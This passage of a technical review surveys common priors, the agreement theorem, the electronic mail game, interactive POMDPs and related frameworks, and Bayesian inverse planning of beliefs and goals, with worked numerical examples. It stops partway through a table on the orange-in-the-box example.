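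If Bob's prior for the high state is 0.8 instead, and nothing else changes, the series that begins with Alice's probability converges to about 0.59, while the one that begins with Bob's converges to about 0.74. Samet's proof treats each agent's types as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from state to state. Taking expectations repeatedly is like running the chain until its starting state no longer affects the probability of being in each state. The simple version of the theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that nobody gives the true state probability zero. *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (Hellman, 2011) extends the theorem to some infinite spaces.

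No finite part of either series would settle whether Alice and Bob have a common prior. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) showed that, as long as agents' priors agree about which states are possible, then for any finite N there is another model that has a common prior and the same first N orders of belief. So an interviewer who stopped after a hundred questions could not rule out a common prior.

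### Agreeing to disagree

The common prior has a surprising consequence, which Robert Aumann proved in 1976. His agreement theorem has these premises:

1. Alice and Bob have the same prior.
2. Each learns something true, knows exactly what they have and have not learned, and updates by Bayes' rule.
3. Their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge.

The two probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge leaves open a set of worlds, which Alice's information divides into groups. In every group, her probability for the event is the same number, p. The prior probability of the event, given the whole set, is an average over these groups, so it is also p. The same reasoning with Bob's groups gives his number, q. Since they share the prior, p = q.

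It isn't enough for them to know each other's probabilities. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and the event is that it lands on 1, 4 or 5. Alice learns whether the roll is 1–2 or 3–6, and Bob learns whether it is 1–3 or 4–6. The roll is 1, so Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. She knows his, because she can tell that he learned "1–3". He knows hers, because it is 1/2 whichever range she learned. But as far as Bob knows, the roll might be 3. If it were, Alice would think it might be 4, 5 or 6, in which case Bob's probability would be 2/3. So Bob does not know that Alice knows his probability.

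Alice and Bob can resolve this disagreement by telling each other their probabilities. When Bob says "1/3", everyone learns that the roll is 1, 2 or 3. If Alice had learned "3–6", she would now know that the roll was 3 and say "0". She says "1/2" instead, so Bob works out that the roll is 1 or 2 and changes his answer to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that, with finitely many states, such an exchange always ends in agreement.

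In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris argues against the common prior because it implies that rational people could not publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people often still do after years of talking. He also asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both in the same way. Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul raise similar concerns about the assumption in their survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, and these concerns are one reason they find some of the usual justifications of Nash equilibrium unsatisfying.

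Aumann defends common priors by arguing that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information, which is close to restating the assumption. Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*, gives more of an argument. If Alice and Bob both think that whatever gave them their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's, their priors must be the same. To keep different priors, they have to disagree about where the priors came from. But people do disagree about this. Alice may well think her education was a better guide to the world than Bob's.

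Another argument for the common prior comes from betting. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which studies what can still be proved without a common prior, describes a result that several economists proved independently. Agents lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that each expects to profit from, whatever they have privately learned. Suppose Alice gives the high state probability 0.5, Bob gives it 0.8, and neither gets a signal. If she sells him a ticket for 65 cents that pays $1 in the high state, each expects to gain 15 cents. An economist who drops the common prior has to explain why people do not make far more bets like this. Risk aversion might be part of the explanation.

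Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, challenges Morris's argument in a different way. Aumann's proof assumes a shared prior, but also that it is common knowledge what the prior is and that both agents update by Bayes' rule, know what they know, and learn only truths. Lederman shows that relaxing any one of these common-knowledge assumptions allows agents who share a prior to disagree openly.

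The die can illustrate the first. In a changed version of the story, if the roll were 4, 5 or 6, Bob would have started out thinking the die was loaded towards 6, and would have given the event probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The roll is still 1, and at that roll both think the die is fair. Bob's probability is now 1/3 whatever the roll, and Alice's is always 1/2, so both are common knowledge and neither person learns anything when they are announced. Alice knows that Bob thinks the die is fair, but Bob does not know that she knows it, which is enough for the theorem's conclusion to fail.

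Lederman's point seems right, and it means that persistent disagreement among scientists or jurors neither refutes nor supports the common prior. Aumann justifies the assumption by arguing that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. That argument would show at most that they share a prior, not that they all know which prior it is.

### The electronic mail game

In the two-signal example, the higher-order beliefs approach 0.5, but ignoring all but the first few orders can be a serious mistake, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) gives the version with the easiest numbers.

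Alice and Bob each decide whether to attack. The state is good or bad with equal probability, and each player's payoff is as follows:

| | The other attacks | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the good state | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Attack in the bad state | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Hold back in either state | 0 | 0 |

In the good state, attacking is worthwhile only if the other player attacks with probability above 0.6. If the good state were common knowledge, both attacking would be an equilibrium, and so would both holding back.

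But only Alice sees the state. If it is good, her computer automatically e-mails Bob's, which confirms receipt, and her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. The players then choose, knowing only how many messages their own computer has sent and received. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If the state is bad, Alice holds back, because attacking loses whatever Bob does.
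2. If Bob receives nothing, either the state is bad (probability 1/2) or it is good and the first message got lost (probability 1/4). So he gives the bad state 2/3, and he holds back.
3. If Alice sends a message and gets no reply, either her message got lost (1/4) or Bob's reply did (1/8). She gives the first possibility 2/3, and in that case Bob holds back. The chance that he attacks is at most 1/3, so she holds back too.
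4. If Bob has replied and hears nothing more, he reasons about Alice as she did about him. The argument repeats for every number of messages.

So nobody ever attacks, not even a player who has sent or received ten messages in total and therefore knows that the state is good, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through ten orders of knowledge.

A more reliable network would not help. If each message is lost with probability ε, a player waiting for a reply assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to their own last message having been lost. This is always above 1/2, so the chance that the other player attacks is below the 0.6 they need. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

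Weinstein and Yildiz then replace the bad state with an excellent one, in which attacking yields 1.2 if the other player attacks and 0.2 if not. Now Alice always attacks when she sees the excellent state, Bob attacks if he hears nothing, and by the same chain of reasoning everyone attacks. A player with ten messages in this game and a player with ten messages in the original both know the good state through ten orders, but only the player in this game attacks, because their beliefs differ at higher orders.

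The two versions are not quite equally robust. In the second, a waiting player needs 1/(2 − ε) to be above 0.6, which requires messages to get lost more than a third of the time. This fits Weinstein and Yildiz's own qualification that nearby models can single out holding back, but not attacking, if the good state must have a prior probability close to 1 instead of only being something the players come to know.

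### How far up the hierarchy matters

Weinstein and Yildiz proved a more general version of the e-mail game result. An action is rationalizable if a player could justify it by some belief about the others, given that the others also choose actions they can justify, and so on. Suppose a type in a finite model has several rationalizable actions. For any one of these actions and any number k, there is another type, with nearly the same beliefs through order k, for which that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one under further small changes in beliefs.

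Game theorists often narrow their predictions by using stricter definitions of rational play. Under this theorem, such a prediction survives small errors about the players' beliefs only if it was already true of every rationalizable action. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, extend the result to repeated games. When a type has only one rationalizable action, though, small changes in its belief hierarchy don't change that action, so the theorem gives reason to worry about distant orders of belief only in some games.

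It also depends on the richness assumption that every action is, in some possible state, the best choice whatever the others do. In the e-mail game, holding back is best in the bad state and attacking is best in the excellent state, whatever the other player does. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* objects that this means dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For example, two firms may be unsure of each other's costs but both be certain that neither would sell at a loss forever.

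The other reply is that nobody reasons this far. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that Harsanyi's framework treats players as if they reasoned to infinite depth, and generalises it to players who reason to only a finite depth. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, apply this idea to Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem and argue that several outcomes can remain possible if players allow for a little naivety in each other.

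The e-mail game shows why this might matter. Suppose Alice and Bob each attack once they have counted five messages, because they then treat the good state as common knowledge. If Alice has counted seven, Bob must have counted six or eight. She can be sure he will attack, so attacking is also her best choice, and the chain of reasoning that otherwise keeps both of them from attacking doesn't apply to her.

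This restores coordination but adds an unknown to the model, because the prediction now depends on the level at which people stop reasoning about each other's beliefs and the level at which they think others stop. Weinstein and Yildiz had suggested that players' beliefs are only partly articulated in their own minds, and they used this to motivate treating two hierarchies as close when they agree up to a high order. Interactive POMDPs, a framework for planning with a model of the other agent, cut the hierarchy off at a finite level from the start.

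## Planning with a model of another agent

### The Recursive Modeling Method

Interactive POMDPs developed from the Recursive Modeling Method, in which an agent chooses an action by working out what the other agents will do. The method was originally designed to coordinate robots in a nuclear reactor. *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995) gives the agent a payoff matrix and a set of possible models of every other agent, with a probability for each model.

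An intentional model contains the other agent's payoff matrix and its models of everyone else, and assumes the agent will pick the action with the highest expected utility. A subintentional model predicts behaviour without beliefs or preferences. For example, if what looks like a robot across the yard might be a piece of furniture, a subintentional model predicts that it will stay put. A no-information model gives every action the same probability.

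The nesting also stops at the no-information model. A real agent has finite information, so at some depth it knows nothing about what the other agent thinks it thinks. Types in game theory continue below that point, but Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the extra levels would contain only more ignorance.

Their example has two robots gathering information in a dangerous area. An observation from a low point is worth 2 and one from a high point is worth 4. Both robots benefit from everything either of them observes, but each pays for its own travel. Robot 1 pays 1 to reach the low point and 2 to reach the high point, while robot 2 pays 2 and 1. Robot 1's payoffs are:

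| Robot 1's action | Robot 2 goes to the low point | Robot 2 goes to the high point | Robot 2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the low point | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Go to the high point | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Trees may be hiding the high point from robot 2. Robot 1 thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that robot 2 can see through them, and has no idea how robot 2 models it. It reasons from the bottom up:

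1. If robot 2 cannot see the high point, it considers robot 1 equally likely to go to the low point or stay put. Going to the low point is then worth 0 to robot 2 and staying is worth 1, so it stays.
2. If robot 2 can see the high point, it considers all three of robot 1's actions equally likely. Going to the high point is worth 3.67 on average, staying is worth 2 and the low point 1.33, so it goes to the high point.
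3. Robot 1 therefore expects robot 2 to go to the high point with probability 0.1 and to stay with probability 0.9. Its own options are worth 1.4 (low), 2 (high) and 0.4 (stay), so it goes to the high point.

Robot 1 should leave the high point to robot 2 only if it thinks robot 2 will go there with a probability above 1/4.

This calculation covers only one decision. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, adds a way for robot 1 to revise the 0.1 after watching robot 2 and to plan several moves ahead.

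### Interactive states and models

Instead of treating a second agent as noise, an I-POMDP puts a model of that agent into the state. If i is the agent doing the planning and j is the other agent, the set of interactive states is

ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

where S is the set of physical states and Mⱼ is the set of possible models of j. In Anne's I-POMDP, one interactive state might be "the marble is in the box, and Sally wants it and gives the basket a probability of 0.9". Anne's belief is a probability distribution over such combinations.

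The subintentional models in Mⱼ include the no-information model and fictitious play, in which i assumes that j draws its actions from a fixed distribution and estimates that distribution from how often j has taken each action. An intentional model is one of j's types, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi split into a belief, which changes with each observation, and a frame, which stays the same. The frame contains j's possible actions and observations, its transition, observation and reward functions, and how it values rewards over time. Sally's frame includes her eyesight and her desire for the marble, while her belief includes where she thinks the marble is.

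If j's belief is itself about i's models, the nesting could go on forever. A finitely nested I-POMDP starts from level-0 agents, which are ordinary POMDPs, and builds up from there, so the calculation terminates.

The framework makes two assumptions about the agents' autonomy:

- **Non-manipulability:** an agent's actions cannot directly change another agent's model. Anne can give Sally a false belief only by changing, or not changing, something that Sally observes.
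- **Non-observability:** an agent cannot directly observe another agent's model. Anne has to infer what Sally believes.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) cites these as an example of how a formalism can contain a psychological theory. The transition function maps physical states and actions to physical states, so one agent cannot directly change another's beliefs (mind control). Likewise, the observation function does not let one agent directly observe another's beliefs (mind reading). The reward function, however, may depend on j's model, so Anne can want Sally to be wrong.

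Under these assumptions, agents can still affect what others can perceive, if the modeller treats the state of the others' sensors as part of the physical world. The assumptions do not fit programs that can read or edit one another's source code.

### The belief update

After each step, i has to work out what j probably did, how the world changed, what j probably observed and what j now believes. If i already knows j's frame, the update is:

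bᵢ′(s′, bⱼ′) = (1/N) × Σ bᵢ(s, bⱼ) × P(aⱼ | bⱼ) × T(s, a, s′) × Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) × Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) × τ(bⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, bⱼ′)

The sum runs over every earlier state s, earlier belief bⱼ, action aⱼ and observation oⱼ. The letter a stands for both agents' actions together, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The factors are:

- bᵢ(s, bⱼ), the probability i gave to this state of the world and this belief of j's before the step;
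- P(aⱼ | bⱼ), the probability that an agent with j's frame and this belief would take action aⱼ, which i finds by solving j's planning problem;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the two actions together turn s into s′;
- Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ), the probability of what i actually observed;
- Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ), the probability that j observed oⱼ, which i did not see;
- τ, which is 1 if an agent that believed bⱼ, did aⱼ and observed oⱼ would now believe bⱼ′, and 0 otherwise.

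This is the POMDP update with added factors for j's action, observation and belief. If j is itself a level-1 agent, calculating τ requires running the same update from j's point of view.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide the probability P(aⱼ | bⱼ) equally among j's optimal actions and give every other action zero, rather than using a softmax. An intentional model therefore gives mistakes zero probability, and i can allow for them only by also including subintentional models.

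### The tiger game with two agents

Alice (agent i) and Bob (agent j) each face the two doors from the tiger problem, with the same rewards and the same 85% accurate hearing. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side before the next step. If Bob opens a door, Alice also hears a creak from that side 90% of the time, and if he listens, she hears no creak 90% of the time.

Neither agent's reward depends directly on what the other does. Bob's actions matter to Alice only because they might move the tiger, which would make the growls she has already heard useless.

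Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a probability of 0.5 for each side, and Alice knows this about Bob. She listens, and by solving Bob's problem she finds that at 0.5 he will certainly listen too. He will hear a growl from the left or the right, after which his probability for the left will be 0.85 or 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, he hears it there 85% of the time, so the first row of her prediction is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. She then hears a growl from the left and no creak.

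| Where the tiger is | Bob's probability for "left" | Alice's prediction | After the growl from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

To get the last column, she multiplies the "left" rows by 0.85 and the "right" rows by 0.15, and divides by the total, 0.5. The silence makes no difference, because she was already sure Bob would listen. She now gives a probability of 0.7225 + 0.1275 = 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745 to Bob leaning left. She is less sure about Bob because he could have misheard too.

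If both listen again and Alice hears the same thing, her probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97, and she thinks it 70% likely that Bob has heard two growls from the left. If Bob has one move remaining, hearing two growls from the left is enough to make him open the right door. So she expects him to open the right door with probability 0.70, listen with probability 0.26 and open the left door with probability 0.04.

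### When the extra modelling pays

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared Alice's I-POMDP with a POMDP that treats Bob as noise. They assumed that Alice starts with no information about Bob's belief. In the noise model, Bob opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8 at every step. An agent with one move left opens a door only if its probability for "left" is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so these figures are right for such an agent if that probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

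With one move left, the two models have exactly the same value. Bob may move the tiger, but the game ends before that can affect Alice.

With two moves left, the I-POMDP has a higher value than the noise model. The advantage comes from knowing how many moves Bob has left, since Alice has not yet gained anything from tracking his beliefs. Bob has more reason to listen while he can still use what he hears, so he is less likely to open a door now than on his last move. A growl that Alice hears now is therefore more likely to remain useful. The noise model uses the same 0.1 at both steps.

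With three moves left, tracking Bob's beliefs also starts to help. After a growl from the left and no creak, Alice predicts that with two moves left, Bob will listen with probability 0.966, open the right door with probability 0.025 and open the left door with probability 0.009. Creaks also become useful, because a creak suggests that the tiger has moved and that Bob, who no longer knows where it is, won't open a door during the next two steps. Alice can then ignore what she heard earlier and rely on two new growls from the same side.

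She still does worse than she would alone, since Bob can move the tiger. The comparison calculates her expected reward assuming that Bob is one of the agents she has modelled, so it shows the value of a correct model but not how well she would do against an opponent she had misjudged.

### What carries over from POMDPs, and what it costs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that several useful properties of POMDPs still hold. For example, Alice's belief, now over interactive states, is still a sufficient statistic, meaning it summarises everything she has observed.

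For finitely nested I-POMDPs, value iteration also converges to a single solution. This procedure calculates the best achievable reward for one step, uses the result to calculate it for two steps, and so on. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and no reward or penalty above 100, 88 rounds starting from zero bring the error below 0.1.

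The value function is also piecewise linear and convex. The expected reward from a fixed plan is a weighted average over interactive states, so it changes linearly with the agent's belief. The best achievable reward is the highest of these lines at each belief. A planner working over a finite number of steps can therefore store a finite set of plans instead of a separate value for every possible belief.

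The problem is still hard despite these results. If an agent considers M models at each level, solving a level-l I-POMDP requires solving about Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Each of those POMDPs is hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve all of them exactly over an infinite horizon. With infinitely nested beliefs, even a single belief update can only be approximated.

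Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, give three reasons why planning with a nested model of another agent takes so much computation: the other agent might hold many different beliefs, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon, and nesting makes both problems worse. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) makes the similar criticism that the space of beliefs grows exponentially with their order. In response, researchers have developed particle filters and other approximate solvers. *NestRL* (2026) models a person and an AI teammate as a finitely nested I-POMDP and trains the AI with learned embeddings that represent its nested beliefs.

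Hoang and Low's own method is to assume that the other agent sees the true state and believes that everyone else does too. The other agent's predicted action then depends only on the state, so the planner needs only one solution per agent at each level, and computation grows linearly with the level instead of exponentially. They prove that, at level 0, the error is small if the agents' sensors and actions are reliable. But an agent that always sees the true state cannot have a false belief, so this method would predict that Sally goes to the box.

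### Neighbouring frameworks

Several other frameworks also deal with agents that affect one another, but they answer different questions:

| Framework | What it describes | Where its predictions come from |
|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | One agent's decisions, from its own point of view | Solving its models of the others, down to level 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | A whole game, from outside | Strategies that are best responses to each other |
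| Decentralised POMDP | A team with a shared reward | A joint plan that a central planner gives to every agent |
| Multi-agent influence diagram | A whole game, as a graph of variables | Nash equilibrium |
| Network of influence diagrams | Several mental models that refer to each other | An equilibrium in which agents may depart from their best responses |
| PsychSim | A simulated group of people | Each simulated person's own models of the others |

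**Nash equilibrium.** In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy alone. A game may have several. If the two robots could both see both points, and this were common knowledge, there would be three equilibria without randomisation. In two of them the robots would take different points, and in the third robot 1 would take the high point while robot 2 stayed put. Robot 1 could not work out from equilibrium alone which to expect, or what to do if robot 2 were not playing an equilibrium strategy. Gmytrasiewicz's *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory* instead has the agent maximise its expected utility given what it knows, without looking for an equilibrium or assuming common knowledge.

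In a **decentralised POMDP**, the agents want the same thing, and they know each other's policies because the planner chose them together. An agent may be uncertain about what a teammate has seen, but not about what it wants or how it will respond to what it sees. This model suits a team of robots with one designer, but not a negotiation.

**Multi-agent influence diagrams.** An influence diagram is a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended these diagrams to several agents.

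In Koller and Milch's example, Alice considers poisoning Bob's tree to get a sea view from her patio. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and call a tree doctor. To decide whether poisoning is worthwhile, Alice needs to know when he would call the doctor. Bob doesn't need to know her strategy, because once he has seen that the tree is sick, the cause makes no difference to whether it will die. An algorithm can therefore solve his decision before hers. Koller and Milch call this kind of dependence strategic relevance and use it to break large games into smaller ones.

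The diagrams can also be much smaller than a game tree. Suppose ten landowners build in turn along a new road. Each makes a yes-or-no choice based on one private yes-or-no fact and on what is on the two plots immediately to the north. The game tree has 2²⁰ endings (about a million), while in the diagram each owner's decision depends on at most eight combinations of facts. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes open-source software for working with these games.

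This kind of diagram represents the game but does not separately represent what each player thinks the game is. One way to get closer to an I-POMDP is to solve an influence diagram for another agent's decision and add the solution to the observer's model as a chance event, as in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013).

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) gives each mental model its own influence diagram and adds nodes for which diagram one agent thinks another is using. The links between diagrams can form a loop, so the network can represent "I think that you think that I think" without a bottom level. The network also distinguishes an agent's best response from what the agent will actually do. Any such network has an equivalent game with types, but the network can be exponentially smaller than the game. It also keeps an agent's private information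 separate from its way of reasoning, whereas a type combines the two.

Gal and Pfeffer tested the idea on repeated rock-paper-scissors. If a pattern in Alice's past moves suggests that she will play rock, Bob should play paper. If Alice expects that, she should play scissors. If Bob expects that, he should play rock, and if Alice expects that, she should play paper. Each of her three moves now has a justification, so further levels would repeat the cycle. Their program estimated from recent rounds which kind of reasoning the opponent was using. It won all its matches against the top ten entrants from an earlier programming competition.

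Gal and Pfeffer limited the opponents to the last 100 rounds and stopped the competition's winner from switching to random play when it was losing. They did this to test whether the program could identify an opponent's reasoning, so the matches are weaker evidence of its strength as a player. In the original competition, programs that always played the equilibrium finished in the middle because they broke even against everyone.

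David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella presented the simulation tool **PsychSim** in 2005, with school violence as an example. Each simulated person has goals, beliefs and models of the others, including models of the others' models. Each decides whether to believe a message partly by considering who sent it. The agents reason much as in an I-POMDP, but an I-POMDP calculates what one agent should do, while PsychSim is meant to show users how a whole group behaves under various assumptions.

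### What happens at level 0

Planning with an I-POMDP does not require choosing between equilibria, but it does require an assumption about how level-0 agents expect others to behave. The two robots show how much this assumption can matter. Suppose robot 1 now thinks there is a 0.5 probability that robot 2 can see the high point.

If robot 2 considers all of robot 1's actions equally likely, it will go to the high point whenever it can see that point. Robot 1 then expects 3 from the low point and 2 from the high point, so it goes to the low point. But suppose that whenever robot 2 can see the high point, it is at least 80% sure robot 1 is going there. Robot 2 will then stay put or, if it is certain, may do equally well at the low point. Robot 1 should now go to the high point.

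Each answer is rational given its starting assumption, but the two lead the robots towards different equilibria of the game in which both can see everything. Nash equilibrium does not determine which of these the robots should play, and the ambiguity remains here because the result depends on the choice of level-0 model.

Equal probabilities are a convenient default, and Hoang and Low also start from them. But these probabilities reflect the modeller's own lack of information about what the other agent will do, and using them at level 0 treats them as what another agent expects. People, at least, usually have some idea of what others are likely to do.

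Adding more levels of reasoning does not necessarily correct a bad starting point. In rock-paper-scissors, Alice may just follow the pattern and play rock. If Bob overestimates how much she reasons, he may expect paper, play scissors and lose.

### The prior over models

The agent also needs a probability for each model before it has seen the other agent act. If it gives the correct model a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability.

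Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and is certain that Bob's probability is 0.5. But someone has told Bob that the tiger is on the left. He opens the right door, and the tiger moves to a random side. Alice hears a creak from the right and a growl from the left. Her model of Bob implies that he is listening, so she dismisses the creak as a false alarm, combines the growl with her earlier belief, and arrives at 0.97. The correct probability is 0.85, because her earlier evidence predates the tiger's move. If this is her last move, she opens the right door expecting a reward of about 6.7, but the true expected reward is −6.5.

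If she had given a 5% probability to a no-information model of Bob, the creak would have raised it to 19%. Her probability for the left would still have been 95%, so one creak would not have saved her, but she could have learned from further surprises.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list the choice of prior as an open problem. They suggest giving more weight to models that a short program can describe. Hoang and Low note that one approximate solver requires the candidates to include the other agent's true initial belief, which the planner often does not know in practice.

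### The self-reference limit

An agent could remedy this by including every computable model of the other agent, but it could not respond optimally to each of them and still be computable. A repeated game of matching pennies shows why. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match.

1. Take any program that Alice might use, however sophisticated.
2. Write a program for Bob that runs Alice's program on the moves so far, finds out what she will show next, and shows the opposite. Alice loses every round.
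3. Bob's program is an ordinary program, so a different player could run it, see what he will show next, and win every round. This does not cause an endless loop, because Bob's program simulates Alice's original program and not the new player.
4. Alice's program is therefore not optimal against Bob's. Since the same construction works for any program she might use, no program is optimal against every other.

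Randomising does not avoid the problem. If Alice shows each side half the time, Bob cannot make her lose every round. But she still wins only half the rounds against some programs that a better-informed player could beat every time.

In an I-POMDP, a level-l Alice models others only up to level l − 1. The Bob in step 2 contains a complete copy of her, so her models do not include him. Raising her level does not help, because Bob can copy the higher-level Alice too. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also depend on self-reference.

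*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proves a stronger result about single opponents. In many repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs have no computable best response. *A complete characterization of infinitely repeated two-player games* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2023) identifies exactly which two-player games allow such programs when players care about their long-run average payoff.

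An agent can still do well against the opponents it is likely to meet. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game learn to predict each other, and approach a Nash equilibrium, if each player's prior gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Such a prior contains a "grain of truth". For many years, researchers could construct only small sets of strategies for which every player's prior could contain a grain of truth, because each set had to include the best responses of players reasoning about that same set.

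*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) and its successor by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a much larger set, which contains every computable strategy and the best responses of the Bayesian players who consider them. The players consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Its answers must be consistent with the behaviour they produce, and it can randomise where a definite answer would contradict itself. In matching pennies, for example, each player can consistently predict that the other will show heads half the time.

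With such an oracle, Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium results from learning instead of being assumed. Wyeth and colleagues also show that the strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to them, but in general no one can tell how close the current approximation is.

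## Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

An I-POMDP agent uses its model of another agent to predict what that agent will do. Inverse planning uses the same kind of model to work backward from an observed action to the goals and beliefs that would have led a planner to choose it.

Several explanations usually fit the same action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down a street when she pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, or she may be behaving erratically. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs both assumptions about what people are likely to want and a theory of how they act on it.

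### Inferring a goal from a path

The simplest models assume that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings, so that only its goal is in question. By Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

∝ means "is proportional to", since the formula leaves out the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To find P(actions | goal), the observer solves the agent's planning problem for that goal and assumes the agent chooses actions by softmax, which makes short routes likely and detours unlikely but possible.

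Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, to 16 people, who rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. In some mazes the dot had to get past a wall, and the quickest route to B went through a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall instead, people rated A almost twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest steps fitted both goals equally well, because they took into account that it had not gone through the gap.

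In a second experiment, another group of 16 participants saw a longer path and judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier moment. The table compares both sets of judgements with three inverse-planning models and a simple heuristic that takes the agent's goal to be whatever it most recently moved towards.

| Model | Correlation with judgements of the current goal | Correlation with judgements of an earlier goal |
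|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One fixed goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The fixed-goal models did badly in the second experiment because they had to give the same answer for every moment on a path. The heuristic did nearly as well as the best model because most paths had one obvious interpretation. Its errors came mainly from cases like the gap in the wall, where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. The evidence that people consider the whole path therefore comes from a fairly small part of the data.

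### Adding beliefs and perception

None of these models can explain why someone would look for something that isn't there. In an example from the later paper by Baker and colleagues, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to the other side of the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although it never appears in the scene.

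Their model, Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), treats the student as a POMDP agent and infers his beliefs, desires and percepts together. For a single action, the calculation is:

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

Here s is the state of the world, o is what the agent sees, b₀ and b₁ are its beliefs before and after seeing it, d is its desires and a is its action. Each factor on the right describes one part of the process:

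- **Planning**, P(a | b₁, d), is the probability that an agent with this belief and these desires would take this action. The model assumes softmax choice and a small cost for every step.
- **Belief update**, P(b₁ | o, b₀), says how the agent's belief changes when it sees o. The agent follows Bayes' rule.
- **Perception**, P(o | s), says what the agent would see in this state. In the food-truck scenes, it sees everything in its direct line of sight.
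- **The prior**, P(b₀, d, s), is how likely the observer considers each combination of initial belief, desires and state before watching.

For a longer path, the model repeats the first three factors at every step. The observer is a level-1 agent watching a level-0 agent.

### The orange in the box

An example shows how the calculation separates beliefs from desires, and when it fails to. A person can take apples in plain view or walk past them to a closed box that holds either an orange or nothing. Walking to the box lowers their utility by 2, and they can't go back for the apples. Their preferred fruit is worth 10 to them and the other fruit is worth 4. They assign a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 to the box holding an orange. The observer considers the four combinations of desire and belief equally likely and sets β to 0.5.

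For a person who prefers oranges and expects one, the box is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 and the apples are worth 4. The difference is 3, so the probability of walking to the box is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 3)) = 0.82. The other rows follow the same way.

| Desire and belief | Value of the box | Value of the apples | Probability of walking | Posterior after the walk | Posterior after taking the apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
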